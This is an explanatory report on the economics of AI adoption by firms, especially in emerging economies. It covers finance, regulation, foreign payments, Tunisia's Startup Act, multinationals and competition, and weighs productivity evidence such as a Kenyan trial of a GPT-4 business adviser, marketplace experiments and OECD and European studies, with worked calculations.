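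According to the World Bank, the companies in the International Finance Corporation's surveys all had outside investors, yet only about 40 percent of them used AI in June 2025. Having investors was therefore not enough to make a company adopt AI, and it is unlikely to explain much of the later rise in AI use, because the companies in both surveys had them.

Finance probably matters more for start-ups that build AI products, which can spend years developing them before they have any customers. Venture capital funds are usually set up as limited partnerships, in which investors can lose only what they put in. The World Bank notes that some countries' laws don't fully recognise this form, which reduces funding for young firms. A resulting shortage of local AI products could hold back even ordinary firms that can borrow easily.

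### Regulation

The World Bank reports that firms in Bangladesh name the cost of complying with regulations as one of the top obstacles to adopting new hardware or software. Large firms were especially likely to name this obstacle, perhaps because they face stricter rules or because they buy more software and so encounter the rules more often. The Bank's source dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and covers technology in general.

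Other regulations affect which firms exist. New firms in Ethiopia must show a lease for a physical office to get a tax identification number, which in effect excludes digital businesses run from the owner's home. A 2025 start-up law includes provisions to deal with this, but by March 2026 the government had not issued the directives to implement them.

A survey of registered firms can't detect the effect of such a rule, because the firms it keeps out are not on the register. Suppose a country has 1,000 registered firms, of which 200 use AI, and an office rule keeps out 50 digital businesses, of which 35 would use it. Without the rule the adoption rate would be

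(200 + 35) ÷ (1,000 + 50) ≈ 22 percent

instead of 20, though no existing firm would have changed its mind. Some of the excluded owners probably work informally and use AI anyway. But they would find it harder to win large customers or borrow.

**Uncertainty about data rules.** A firm can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that may or may not arrive. Suppose the container factory could spend $8,000 to move its customer records to a foreign cloud service and use AI on them, gaining $3,000 a year for five years. There is an even chance that, after the first year, a new law will forbid keeping such records abroad. Ignoring interest, the expected profit from investing now is

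3,000 − 8,000 + 0.5 × 12,000 = $1,000

If the factory waits a year and invests only if the law doesn't pass, its expected profit is

0.5 × (12,000 − 8,000) = $2,000

The firm therefore does better to wait, even though investing now would also be profitable on average. A free chatbot requires no such investment, so this kind of uncertainty should hold back deeper uses of AI the most.

*Emerging divides in the transition to artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper, lists legal and data-protection concerns among the factors that can slow adoption. In the World Bank's survey, fewer firms gave "laws and regulations" as their main reason for not using AI than gave lack of knowledge or high cost. A firm discovers the legal problems only when it is fairly close to adopting a tool, so this answer may become more common as firms try more ambitious uses.

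Tax rules can also push firms towards AI when a worker would do the job better. The Bank cites an estimate that American businesses pay less than 5 percent tax on automation equipment and software, but have paid an average of 25 percent on hiring people for the same tasks. If software and a worker each cost $10,000 before tax, the software costs about $10,500 after tax and the worker about $12,500, so the worker would have to produce about 19 percent more to be worth hiring.

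### Paying a foreign supplier

Most leading AI models belong to foreign companies. A firm that wants to build a model into its own software usually connects to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The supplier charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The container factory might pay only a few dollars a month to have a model read a few hundred emailed orders, but it needs a card that the supplier accepts and a bank that will provide the foreign currency.

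Many AI platforms sell tokens only to customers with a credit or debit card, according to the World Bank. In 2024, 8.5 percent of people in low-income countries with available data had a debit card, and 1.8 percent had a credit card. The Bank adds that firms may struggle to obtain foreign currency. It says the most advanced firms can often get round such barriers, while smaller ones cannot. A large company might, for example, pay through a foreign subsidiary.

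A firm that can't pay can still use a free chatbot, so payment problems should reduce the use of agents and automated workflows more than chatbot use. Among larger firms in the six emerging economies, agents and automation are rarer relative to chatbots than in the United States. However, weaker digital records or less experience with AI would produce the same pattern.

There is no good estimate of how many firms have payment problems. The card figures cover individuals, and formal firms are much more likely than the average person to have a card. The six surveyed countries don't include any low-income countries, where cards are rarest. The published list of reasons for not using AI doesn't include payment problems, so a firm that couldn't get dollars may have answered "too expensive".

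### Tunisia's Startup Act

Tunisia's Startup Act deals with several of these obstacles at once. Qualifying start-ups receive an official label that brings tax exemptions, lower social security contributions, simpler customs procedures and easier access to foreign currency. The Global Entrepreneurship Network's *The Tunisian Startup Act* describes an International Technology Card that lets start-ups buy online in foreign currency. They may also open foreign-currency bank accounts. In principle, a labelled start-up could use the card to buy access to a foreign AI model.

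Ali, Cali and Rijkers (2025), in *Promoting Innovative Startups*, used selection records to compare changes in start-ups that narrowly got the label with changes in those that narrowly missed it. Firms close to the cutoff are probably similar in unmeasured ways, such as the founder's talent, so this is much better than comparing labelled start-ups with all others. The results apply mainly to borderline cases, and the label's effect on the most promising applicants may have been larger or smaller.

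The label increased firms' survival by 18 percentage points, according to the World Bank. It also increased employment, but the size of that gain is unclear. The World Bank reports that eligible firms added 2 workers on average, "compared with 1.8 workers in noneligible firms". If 1.8 is the number of workers the other firms added, the label created only 0.2 jobs per firm. If it is those firms' average size, the label roughly doubled employment. Ali and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the programme is cost-effective.

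Neither survival nor employment measures AI use. Higher survival could raise the number of firms that use AI without changing any firm's decision about whether to adopt it. If 18 more start-ups in every 100 survive and half of those use AI, nine more firms use AI. The evaluation also measures the combined effect of the whole bundle, so the gains may have come from the tax exemptions rather than the currency card. To study payments, researchers could compare how much start-ups that narrowly won and those that narrowly lost spent on foreign software before and after the winners received the card.

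### Exporters and multinationals

In the World Bank's survey, firms that exported, directly or through another company, were at least 13 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms in the same country and sector. Their lead in sophisticated use was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Exporting could plausibly lead a firm to adopt AI. If the container factory began selling to a German supermarket chain, it would have emails to translate, quality certificates to prepare and a buyer that complains about every cracked lid. Higher sales would also spread the cost of an inspection camera over more lids. But exporting has fixed costs, such as finding buyers and meeting foreign standards, and generally only the better firms can afford them, so those firms might have adopted AI anyway.

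The survey suggests that differences in productivity are not the main explanation. Firms with twice the labour productivity were less than 1 point more likely to use AI, so even if exporters were twice as productive as other firms, this would explain very little of the gap. Size could explain more. Suppose 60 percent of exporters have 20 or more workers, compared with 25 percent of other firms. Chatbot use is 10 points higher among firms of that size, so size would account for

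(0.60 − 0.25) × 10 = 3.5 points

Management, foreign ownership and workers' use of computers might account for much of the rest. Similarly, small firms in Southeast Asia that sold to multinationals in their own countries used more digital tools than similar firms, but multinationals may prefer suppliers that already have digital systems.

*AI Diffusion Within Multinationals* (Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2026) followed about 30,000 multinationals and their plants in 30 countries from 2016 to 2022. Multinationals were more likely to use machine learning than domestic firms with several plants, which were in turn more likely to use it than firms with one plant.

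Some of this gap is arithmetic, because the comparison counts a firm as a user if any of its plants uses AI. If every plant had a 5 percent chance of using AI, regardless of who owned it, a firm with one plant would have a 5 percent chance of counting as a user. For a firm with 12 plants the chance would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

Comparing a multinational's plant with a similar domestic plant in the same town would be a fairer test of foreign ownership.

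The study's evidence on how AI spreads inside multinationals is more useful. They typically tried it in a few plants, then extended it to some of the others. Plants that already had enterprise resource planning software were about 38 percentage points more likely to be among the first to adopt AI, and plants with cloud computing about 21 points. Doubling the number of AI research institutions within 50 kilometres raised a plant's chance of adopting early by only about half a point. It didn't raise the chance of adopting later, so multinationals may carry AI to places far from AI research.

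In preliminary results from Calvino and colleagues, having a sister plant that adopted AI early made a plant 36 percentage points more likely to adopt it too. The estimate rose to 73 points when they used only the differences in early adoption that came from being near AI research. This estimate assumes that the early plant's location affects its sister plants only through that plant's own use of AI, which could be wrong if companies that put plants near universities are keener on technology everywhere.

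Only six of the 30 countries are emerging economies (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Mexico and Thailand), and the data end in the year ChatGPT appeared. The results are of little use for understanding the adoption of chatbots, which a local firm can try without a foreign parent. They are more relevant to tools like the inspection camera, because an affiliate could copy a system that already works in another plant.

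### Competition

A firm that faces no competition still gains from cutting its costs, but it loses less if it doesn't. Suppose forecasting software costs the container factory $3,500, including reorganisation, and saves it $5,000. If an import ban protects the factory, the owner might decide that a $1,500 profit isn't worth the effort. If a rival is about to use the same software to undercut the factory and take orders that bring in $10,000 of profit, adopting the software also lets the factory keep those orders, so it is worth $11,500.

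Competition can also discourage investment in AI. If rivals could copy a custom-built tool within months, prices would fall before a factory had recovered the cost of developing it. Thin profit margins leave firms less cash for experiments. In theory, therefore, more competition could either increase or reduce AI adoption, and the effect may differ between tools that firms buy and tools they build.

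The World Bank argues that state ownership, weak competition policy and rules favouring domestic firms reduce the pressure to invest in technology, including AI, but it does not estimate the effect for AI. Evidence from earlier technologies suggests that new firms concentrate on new products, while established ones improve their internal processes. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start, without having to change old routines. If this is right, barriers to entry would reduce AI use even if competition did not affect existing firms.

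Competition among suppliers also matters. India gradually opened its telecommunications industry, eventually allowing full foreign ownership, and the Bank credits the resulting competition with a rapid rise in internet use. A few companies dominate the supply of AI models, chips and cloud services. The Bank warns that free access can tie customers to one supplier, which may later charge them. Switching would be much harder for a factory that had built its ordering system around one company's model than for a grocer using a chatbot.

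### Comparisons between countries

The Milken Institute's *Examining the Gap Between AI Use and Impact* compares countries' scores on the institute's Global Opportunity Index, which rates how attractive they are to investors, with data on AI use from surveys by Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services, a seller of cloud computing. Across about 18 countries, the score for institutions had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of firms that use AI for more than basic tasks. In Belgium, Ireland and Britain, which have some of the highest scores, about a fifth of firms do so, compared with about a tenth in Greece and Poland. The correlation was strongest for transparency and public governance.

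The share of firms using any AI was strongly associated with the country's score for financial services, particularly the part of that score that measures access to finance. In most of the countries, more than a third of firms named upfront costs as a key barrier.

The institute writes that institutions account for 71.6 percent of the variation in deeper AI use. This figure is the square of the correlation, so it shows only that a straight line fits the countries' scores fairly well, not that better institutions would produce 71.6 percent of the difference.

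Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even with 18 countries the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.64 to 0.94. The larger problem is that well-governed countries also tend to be richer and better educated, with faster internet connections. If a is the correlation of AI use with income and b is the correlation of institutions with income, the correlation that remains between countries of equal income is

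(0.85 − ab) ÷ √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.9, this is only 0.21, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 18 countries. If both are 0.8, it is 0.58. The institute's simple regression doesn't adjust for income, so we can't tell from it which case is more accurate.

AI can improve a country's access to finance as well as depend on it. According to the World Bank, Indian lenders used machine learning to judge people by their digital activity, which let them lend to more people.

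Many changes that come with economic development might predict AI use, and *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, finds that population ageing does. It uses a language model to analyse how 89,380 firms in 144 countries described their recent innovations, and classifies 1.9 percent as having adopted AI, automation or robots in their production processes. The share was about 0.6 percentage points higher with every 10 additional people over 64 per 100 people of working age, even after controlling for national income, internet use and firm size.

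Ageing could raise adoption by making workers scarce. But Nguyen acknowledges that countries with older populations may also have better institutions, so the two studies may partly be measuring the same thing. The firm data don't separate the two explanations, because every firm in a country has the same ageing population and the same government. The comparison is therefore between countries, and there are fewer than 150 of them. It is also mostly about machines, since only 221 of the 1,656 adopters explicitly mentioned AI.

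Some emerging economies don't fit the Milken pattern. Thailand's banks lend far more relative to GDP than Nigeria's do, yet AI use is far more common among Nigerian firms. Two countries can't overturn a correlation, but they suggest that something other than a strong financial system leads firms to try chatbots.

Comparing firms within one country avoids some of these problems. No study from 2025 or 2026 has yet used such a comparison to isolate the effect of credit, regulation or competition on AI adoption in an emerging economy. Researchers could start with the World Bank's Indian AI data, linked to the firms' earlier interviews. If 200 of the 1,355 firms had wanted a loan and failed to get one, the margin of error for the gap in AI use between them and the rest would be

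1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 × (1 ÷ 200 + 1 ÷ 1,155)) ≈ 0.06

or 6 points, enough to detect a gap of 10. Researchers would still have to account for how well each firm was run, because banks tend to turn down badly run firms, and those firms use less AI anyway.

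## What adoption does to a firm's productivity

The claim that AI raises productivity can refer to any of three quantities. A time saving is how much less time a worker takes to finish a task with AI. A firm's productivity gain is the change in its output per worker, or per unit of all inputs, caused by adopting AI. An adopter premium is the productivity gap between firms that use AI and firms that don't. A firm's workers can save a lot of time on tasks without the firm having any productivity gain, and adopters can have a large premium even if AI hasn't raised their productivity.

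### From a faster task to a more productive firm

Suppose a firm's staff spend a tenth of their time writing emails, and a chatbot cuts that time by 30 percent. If s is the share of working time that a task takes and r is the time saving, output per hour can rise by at most

1 ÷ (1 − s × r) − 1 = 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ≈ 3 percent

The firm gets the full 3 percent only if its staff fill all the freed time with work as useful as the rest of their day. If they use only half of it that way, the gain is about 1.5 percent.

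At the imaginary container factory, only 10 of the 80 employees work in the office, so the same chatbot would free less than 0.4 percent of the factory's working hours. The factory would not produce any more lids, because its moulding machines limit output. It could try to save on wages instead, but 3 percent of ten people's time is about a third of one job, which is too little to cut a clerk's position.

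This limit applies only to time savings. A clerk who uses a chatbot to answer a German buyer the same evening might win an order worth far more than the minutes saved.

The best-known estimates of AI's productivity gains on single tasks range from about 15 percent in customer support to 55.8 percent in computer programming, according to *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Even if programming takes a tenth of a firm's working time and AI cuts that time by 55.8 percent, the firm's output per hour can rise by only about 6 percent.

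An adopter premium combines the effect of AI with selection, meaning any lead that adopters already had. Suppose the container factory produces $20,000 per worker, while similar factories average $17,000. After it adopts AI, its output per worker rises by 3 percent, to $20,600. In a survey, it would then appear 21 percent more productive than factories without AI.

The World Bank's survey of six emerging economies implies a fairly small premium. Firms with twice the labour productivity were less than 1 percentage point more likely to use AI, and one can turn that result round:

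premium ≈ 0.012 × variance of log productivity ÷ (adoption rate × (1 − adoption rate))

With an adoption rate of 28 percent and a standard deviation of log productivity between 1 and 1.5, AI users would be roughly 6 to 14 percent more productive than similar firms. Selection could account for the entire difference.

### The Kenyan trial

The best evidence on small firms in a poorer country comes from *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, which reports a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan business owners. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited the owners from May 2023 through an advertisement on Meta's platforms that did not mention AI, partly to avoid attracting people especially keen on it. The researchers excluded anyone who did not run a business, missed one of the three initial surveys or failed basic attention checks.

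The owners were 26 years old on average, and about two thirds were men. Their most common businesses were food, clothing and farming, and their profits averaged about 19,600 Kenyan shillings (roughly $140) a month. They were unusual for small traders because 53 percent had completed college and 36 percent already used ChatGPT at least once a week.

The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive an AI adviser and the other 318 to receive links to business training guides. The researchers expected the guides to have little effect. The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and owners wrote to it on WhatsApp. It was instructed to find out about the business, offer three to five practical and inexpensive suggestions, and explain any of them further on request. The researchers warned owners that some advice could be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about what to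 follow.

Owners got access after the third survey, which was mostly complete by early August 2023. Four more surveys had followed by early November, and 97 percent of owners completed every survey. Otis and colleagues combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index of business performance.

The trial found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. If the adviser had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 32 percent of the time. In the later surveys, monthly profit averaged 25,987 shillings for owners with the adviser and 25,699 for the others, a gap of 1 percent.

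The true average effect could still differ from zero. Profits vary so much that this simple comparison has a margin of error of up to 19 percent either way. The researchers' estimate is more precise because it adjusts for each owner's earlier performance, but it could still have missed a gain or loss of a few percent.

Otis and colleagues also divided owners into stronger and weaker performers, splitting them at the median of their performance before the trial. The table gives the published results, with p-values from the online appendix. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this large.

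| Group | Effect of the AI adviser | p-value | p-value corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | Not distinguishable from zero | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An earlier working paper by Otis and colleagues put the loss at about 8 percent and the gain at just over 15 percent. The evidence for the gain is weaker, so the published abstract says only that high performers "may have benefited".

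### Why the same adviser might help one owner and harm another

The two halves used the adviser in similar ways. About 90 percent of the weaker owners and 86 percent of the stronger ones asked it something, and the typical user in each half received 15 pieces of advice. The topics were similar too. Otis and colleagues conclude that the difference in results came from which suggestions owners carried out.

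Suppose the adviser makes five suggestions that would change an owner's profit by −10, 0, 0, +5 and +15 percent. The average is a 2 percent gain, but the owner could lose 10 percent or gain 15 depending on which suggestion they choose. Judgement matters less with a tool for a narrow task, where most suggestions are about equally good.

Advice that sounds sensible for any shop, such as cutting prices, can reduce profit. If a grocer pays $8 for a bag of rice and sells it for $10, a 10 percent discount halves her profit on each bag, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

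The researchers asked owners to describe the changes they had made. Among weaker owners, 41 percent of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect on the share among stronger owners. Stronger owners with the adviser used more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than those without it, which suggests that their changes were more specific to their businesses. One began using solar power during blackouts, and another added phone repairs to a shop.

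This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the trial's main results. About 55 percent of stronger owners without the adviser also mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41 percent of weaker ones, so these tactics alone are not a sign of a failing business. They may suit a shop with healthy margins but harm one with thin margins, or the weaker owners may have used them badly. The researchers also assigned the adviser at random, not the individual suggestions, so they can't show that discounts caused the losses.

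### How far to trust results for half a sample

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference by luck. Otis and colleagues report three divisions: by earlier performance, by gender and by frequent use of ChatGPT. If the adviser had the same effect on everyone and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent

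The p-values in the table are corrected only for the four results shown there. A separate correction for the three subgroup comparisons raises the p-value for earlier performance from 0.01 to 0.03, so that difference remains significant at the 5% level. There was no clear difference by gender or by use of ChatGPT.

Each half contained only about 160 owners with the adviser, so the sizes of the gain and loss are uncertain even if their directions are right. The division is also based on profit and revenue, which depend on location and luck as well as ability. An owner in the weaker half might be an excellent manager who opened a stall six months earlier. Because the trial did not assign owners to be strong or weak, it does not show that strengthening a weak business would let its owner benefit from AI.

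The trial relied on owners' own reports of revenue and profit, and its surveys covered at most about three months with the adviser, which may be too short for an advertising campaign to pay off. Owners in the comparison group could keep using ChatGPT, so the trial measures what the adviser added to the AI they already had. The adviser used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A newer model might give fewer generic suggestions, though owners would still have to choose which suggestions to follow.

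The randomised trial with start-ups had a better result, but it tested case studies rather than an AI adviser. In both trials the researchers chose who got help, so neither measures what happens to a firm that decides for itself to adopt AI.

### AI in an online marketplace

Fang and colleagues studied a company that could test its uses of AI before relying on them. It runs one of the largest cross-border marketplaces, with customers in over 100 countries and hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small. Chinese suppliers provide most of the products it sells directly. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company ran seven randomised experiments, with samples of 30,000 to over 13 million shoppers or products.

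For five of them, Fang and colleagues had detailed data on sales:

| Use of AI | What shoppers got without it | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Rewording searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation of the search | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Descriptions by people, often very short or missing | +2.1% |
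| Writing personalised phone messages | About 2,000 standard messages | +1.6%, not clearly different from zero |
| Writing titles for Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not clearly different from zero |

In the other two experiments, AI helped contest customers' payment disputes and translated live chats. The company reported a 15 percent increase in the success rate for disputes and 5.2 percent higher customer satisfaction with chats, but gave no margins of error.

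The gains were largest where the company had been doing least. AI descriptions increased sales by 6.5 percent for products that had under 50 words of text, and had no clear effect on products with longer descriptions. The chatbot's 16.3 percent gain is relative to having no service. When the company compared human agents alone with a combination of AI and human agents, the combination raised spending by 11.5 percent, though that estimate is less certain. A small seller who can't afford staff to answer questions in Polish is in much the same position as the company was without any service.

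More shoppers bought something, but spending per buyer stayed about the same. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, so there is little sign that AI led people to make purchases they regretted.

Higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profit, and on a marketplace they may come partly at the expense of other sellers. If the container factory sells its tubs online and AI improves its product page, it might take orders from a rival whose page is still blank. Once the rival improves its page too, the factory could lose much of the gain. The experiments measured short-run effects when only a small share of shoppers saw the AI versions.

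Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive results add about $5 a year in sales per consumer, which is probably too high. They multiply the chatbot's gain of $0.274 by six, assuming that a typical consumer will use it every two months, but the experiment covered only people who had asked for help. If one consumer in ten asks for help that often, the chatbot adds $0.16 a year per consumer instead of $1.64, and the upper estimate of the total falls from $5.18 to about $3.70.

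Managers also chose uses of AI that looked promising, so the results do not show the average effect of everything a retailer might try. One of the researchers worked for the company and two others consulted for it during the project. The random assignment and the publication of a negative estimate make these ties less worrying.

The estimates are too imprecise to show whether small sellers gained more than large ones. Sellers had a large advantage over the Kenyan owners because the marketplace built the tools, tested them on shoppers and could drop any that failed. A grocer who tries a discount on a chatbot's advice has no comparison group and may not know for months whether it worked.

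### Evidence from richer countries

Larger studies of AI and productivity come mainly from high-income countries. One of these, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), uses survey and financial data on about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States. It estimates that AI raises a European firm's labour productivity by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs in the short run.

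The gain came through capital deepening, meaning firms had more equipment, software or other capital per worker. Total factor productivity may therefore have risen by less than 4 percent. Medium and large firms gained most, and Aldasoro and colleagues find that spending on software, data and training can increase the gain.

To separate the effect of AI from selection, the study matches each European firm with American firms of the same size and sector that have similar innovation, investment, management practices and outside finance. It then uses the adoption rate among those American firms, rather than the European firm's own choice, to measure how far technology was pushing the European firm towards AI.

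Matching European firms to American ones removes some selection bias, such as the effect of a European owner's personal enthusiasm for AI. But the matches depend on the European firm's own traits, including its management and investment. If well-managed firms are more productive for other reasons, and well-managed American firms use more AI, the estimated effect of AI could include an effect of good management. The study's controls for country, sector, year and financial measures may not remove all of this bias. The study also counts a firm as an adopter if it uses "big data analytics and AI", a broader category than chatbots or agents.

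Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee and over 90 percent reported no effect on employment. If all the firms without AI reported no effect on sales per employee, then about 16 percent of the firms using AI (11 ÷ 69) reported one.

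An executive could easily miss a small productivity gain. Price changes or a lost customer may move sales per employee by 5 percent in a year, which would hide a 1 percent gain from AI. Use was also light, at least among the executives, who averaged 1.5 hours a week. If AI cut the time for that work by 30 percent, it saved them about 40 minutes a week, or 1.6 percent of a 40-hour week.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25 percent. These forecasts are weak evidence of what will happen, because most of their firms had seen no effect yet.

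**How much of the productivity premium is selection?** In an OECD study of digital technologies published in January 2026, Calvino and colleagues compared turnover per worker between AI users and other firms of similar size and age in the same industry. AI users had a statistically significant premium in 10 of 14 countries. The premium remained significant only in Belgium and Italy when they also controlled for firms' other digital technologies and, where they had data, for broadband, specialist staff and training.

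The study reports premiums from 7.7 percent in France to 31 percent in Belgium, but these figures are differences in logarithms. The table converts them to ordinary percentages for the ten countries.

| Country | Premium before these controls (%) | Premium after them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 36 | 22 |
| Portugal | 22 | 8 |
| Canada | 20 | 6 |
| Korea | 19 | 2 |
| Estonia | 19 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 18 | 1 |
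| Italy | 17 | 7 |
| Denmark | 12 | 2 |
| Germany | 8 | 3 |
| France | 8 | 0.4 |

Most of the premium disappears, but losing statistical significance does not mean that the premium is zero. In Denmark, Estonia and Germany, the second comparison also uses far fewer firms, which makes the estimates less precise. Across all 14 countries, including the four with no clear premium at the start, the average premium falls from about 15 percent in the first comparison to about 3 percent in the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 percent. These averages give more weight to the more precise estimates. Without Belgium, the second average is about 2 percent and no longer clearly different from zero.

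The remaining 3 percent could be too high an estimate of AI's effect, because the study does not control for management. It could also be too low if firms buy cloud services in order to use AI, because controlling for cloud services then removes part of AI's effect.

The OECD paper also describes forthcoming Danish research by Frederic Warzynski that follows firms over time. Over two years, value added per worker (a firm's sales minus the materials and services it buys, divided by its number of workers) grew 3.7 percent more at early adopters of AI than at other firms. Early adopters also increased their share of technical staff, so AI may not explain all of the extra growth.

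The European, OECD and Danish estimates are all about 3 to 4 percent. But they could share the same bias, since better-run firms adopt more AI in all these countries. Most of the OECD and Danish data also predate the spread of chatbots, and today's far more capable tools may have different effects.

No study offers a comparable estimate for ordinary firms in emerging economies, and a small trial could not provide one. Suppose log productivity still varies between firms with a standard deviation of 0.5 after researchers account for its earlier level. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4 percent gain, which is 0.039 in logs, they would need

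2 × (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.039)² ≈ 2,600 firms

in each group, about eight times as many as in the Kenyan trial.

### The productivity J-curve

Small measured gains might mean that AI does little for most firms, or that its benefits take time. According to the World Bank's *Making AI work*, Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School uses the term J-curve for a pattern in which productivity dips after a firm adopts a technology and later rises above its old level. The dip comes from redesigning work and moving people to new tasks. Staff may also resist, as veteran employees did when a Colombian bank introduced AI tools.

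Suppose the container factory connects AI to its ordering, stock and production planning. In the first year, staff spend 2 percent of their time redesigning routines and learning the system, and output falls by 2 percent, or $32,000. Output is 1 percent above its old level in the second year and 3 percent above it from the third year on. The factory makes up the lost output four months into the third year, but the project would look like a failure if productivity were measured after the first twelve months.

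Part of the dip is an accounting effect. In the first year the factory's staff produced new routines as well as containers, but its accounts record only the containers as output, so measured productivity understates the true figure. Later, the routines help to produce more containers, and because the accounts never recorded those routines as capital, total factor productivity is overstated.

The theory applies mainly to uses of AI that require a firm to reorganise its work. A grocer who asks a chatbot to word a message to a customer has nothing to reorganise, so she should see any benefit at once.

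The J-curve is hard to disprove if its supporters can always answer that the gains are still to come. It becomes testable if researchers say in advance which firms should dip and by when they should recover. Several results would count against it:

- Firms that reorganised heavily around AI are no more productive after, say, five years than similar firms that did not.
- Productivity dips just as much in firms that only use a chatbot as in firms that redesign their work.
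- Firms that reorganise make gains from the start, even after researchers count all the staff time and money they spent on it.

A survey can also show a false J-curve if it leaves out firms that gave up on AI. Suppose ten firms adopt AI and productivity falls 2 percent at each of them in the first year. By the third year, five are 4 percent above their original level, while the other five are still 2 percent below it and drop the tool. A survey of the remaining users would show a 2 percent dip followed by a rise to 4 percent above the original level, although the average for all ten firms is only 1 percent above it. Researchers therefore have to keep tracking firms that stop using AI.

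Existing studies do not settle whether productivity dips after adoption before it rises. The Danish and European studies found gains within a short period and no sign of a dip, though a comparison over two years could miss one in the first few months. The online marketplace's sales also rose immediately, but the sales figures leave out the cost of the earlier months spent training models and preparing the experiments. The executives' reports of no effect are consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but equally consistent with AI having made little difference.

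The J-curve explains the losses among weaker Kenyan owners poorly, because discounts and advertising are not the kind of reorganisation that normally pays off years later. Three months of data can't rule out a recovery, though. The World Bank could test the J-curve in emerging economies by returning to the firms in its 2026 survey, including those that have since given up AI, and asking how much staff time they had spent changing how they work.

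## Whether AI widens the gaps between firms and between countries

If AI raises productivity only at the firms that use it, other firms will fall further behind. People who expect gaps to widen usually rely on four claims:

1. Firms that adopt AI were already more productive than other firms.
2. AI raises their productivity further.
3. The other firms do not catch up later.
4. Competition does not pass the gains on to customers.

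*How Organizations Use AI* cautiously argues that if larger companies with more know-how adopt AI earlier and fit it into their work better, differences between firms could grow even though anyone can buy the same models.

A gap can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the imaginary container factory produces $20,000 per worker and a rival produces $16,000. If AI raises output per worker by 5 percent at both, the difference grows from $4,000 to $4,200, but the factory is still 25 percent ahead. The ratio is the better measure here because the difference grows whenever both firms improve at the same rate.

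### Were adopters already ahead?

In the six emerging economies that the World Bank surveyed, AI users are only about 6 to 14 percent more productive than similar firms. The lead is larger among firms that use AI in more advanced ways. In the World Bank's regressions, the coefficient on the logarithm of productivity is 0.015 for being in the top 10 percent for sophistication. The method that gave 6 to 14 percent for all users then gives

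0.015 × 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17

if the standard deviation of log productivity is 1, and 0.38 if it is 1.5. The most sophisticated users are therefore roughly 18 to 45 percent more productive than other firms. The first claim is fairly weak for chatbots, which are cheap enough for small and unproductive firms to try, and stronger for tools such as agents.

Less productive firms may sometimes have more reason to adopt AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that those that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The paper suggests that AI may not yet have raised productivity, or that companies outside the technology sector with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. This evidence is descriptive and covers some of the world's largest companies, so it is a weak guide to firms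 in Kenya or India.

### Chinese evidence on which firms gain

AI probably raises the average adopter's productivity by a few percent in richer countries. Any such gain widens the gap with firms that never adopt. Among adopters, the gap widens only if AI helps the stronger firms more.

The World Bank reports that AI in China has benefited firms more if they are large, have higher total factor productivity, or are in provinces that export more. It cites Luo, Lei and Hou (2024), *Impact of artificial intelligence technology innovation on total factor productivity*, as an example, but that study compares 30 provinces from 2003 to 2021 and has no firm-level data.

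Luo and colleagues also measure invention rather than use. They count applications for AI patents, give older ones less weight, and divide by population. A province with many AI laboratories scores highly even if its factories use no AI. A factory that buys an AI inspection camera from another province adds nothing to its own province's score.

Taken literally, the main estimates mean that a province that doubles its AI patents per person becomes about 40 to 50 percent more productive. This is implausibly large for an effect of AI alone. Provinces with more AI patents probably also gained better universities, more skilled workers and more advanced industries, and the study's controls may not fully account for these changes.

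Luo and colleagues conclude that AI raises productivity only in provinces with freer markets, more developed finance and better digital infrastructure. They split the provinces in half on each trait and measure productivity in two ways. The table gives their estimates of how strongly productivity rises with AI patents.

| Trait | Less developed half, first measure | More developed half, first measure | Less developed half, second measure | More developed half, second measure |
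|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free markets | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Finance | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Digital infrastructure | 1.56 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

In five of the six comparisons, the estimate is higher in the less developed provinces. The study calls these effects insignificant because they are very imprecise, not because they are small. For digital infrastructure on the first measure, the difference between the two halves is 1.28 with a standard error of about 1.43:

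√(1.42² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.43

The data are therefore consistent with either group benefiting more from AI. The study's abstract also reports that the effect strengthens as productivity rises, but that finding is about provinces too.

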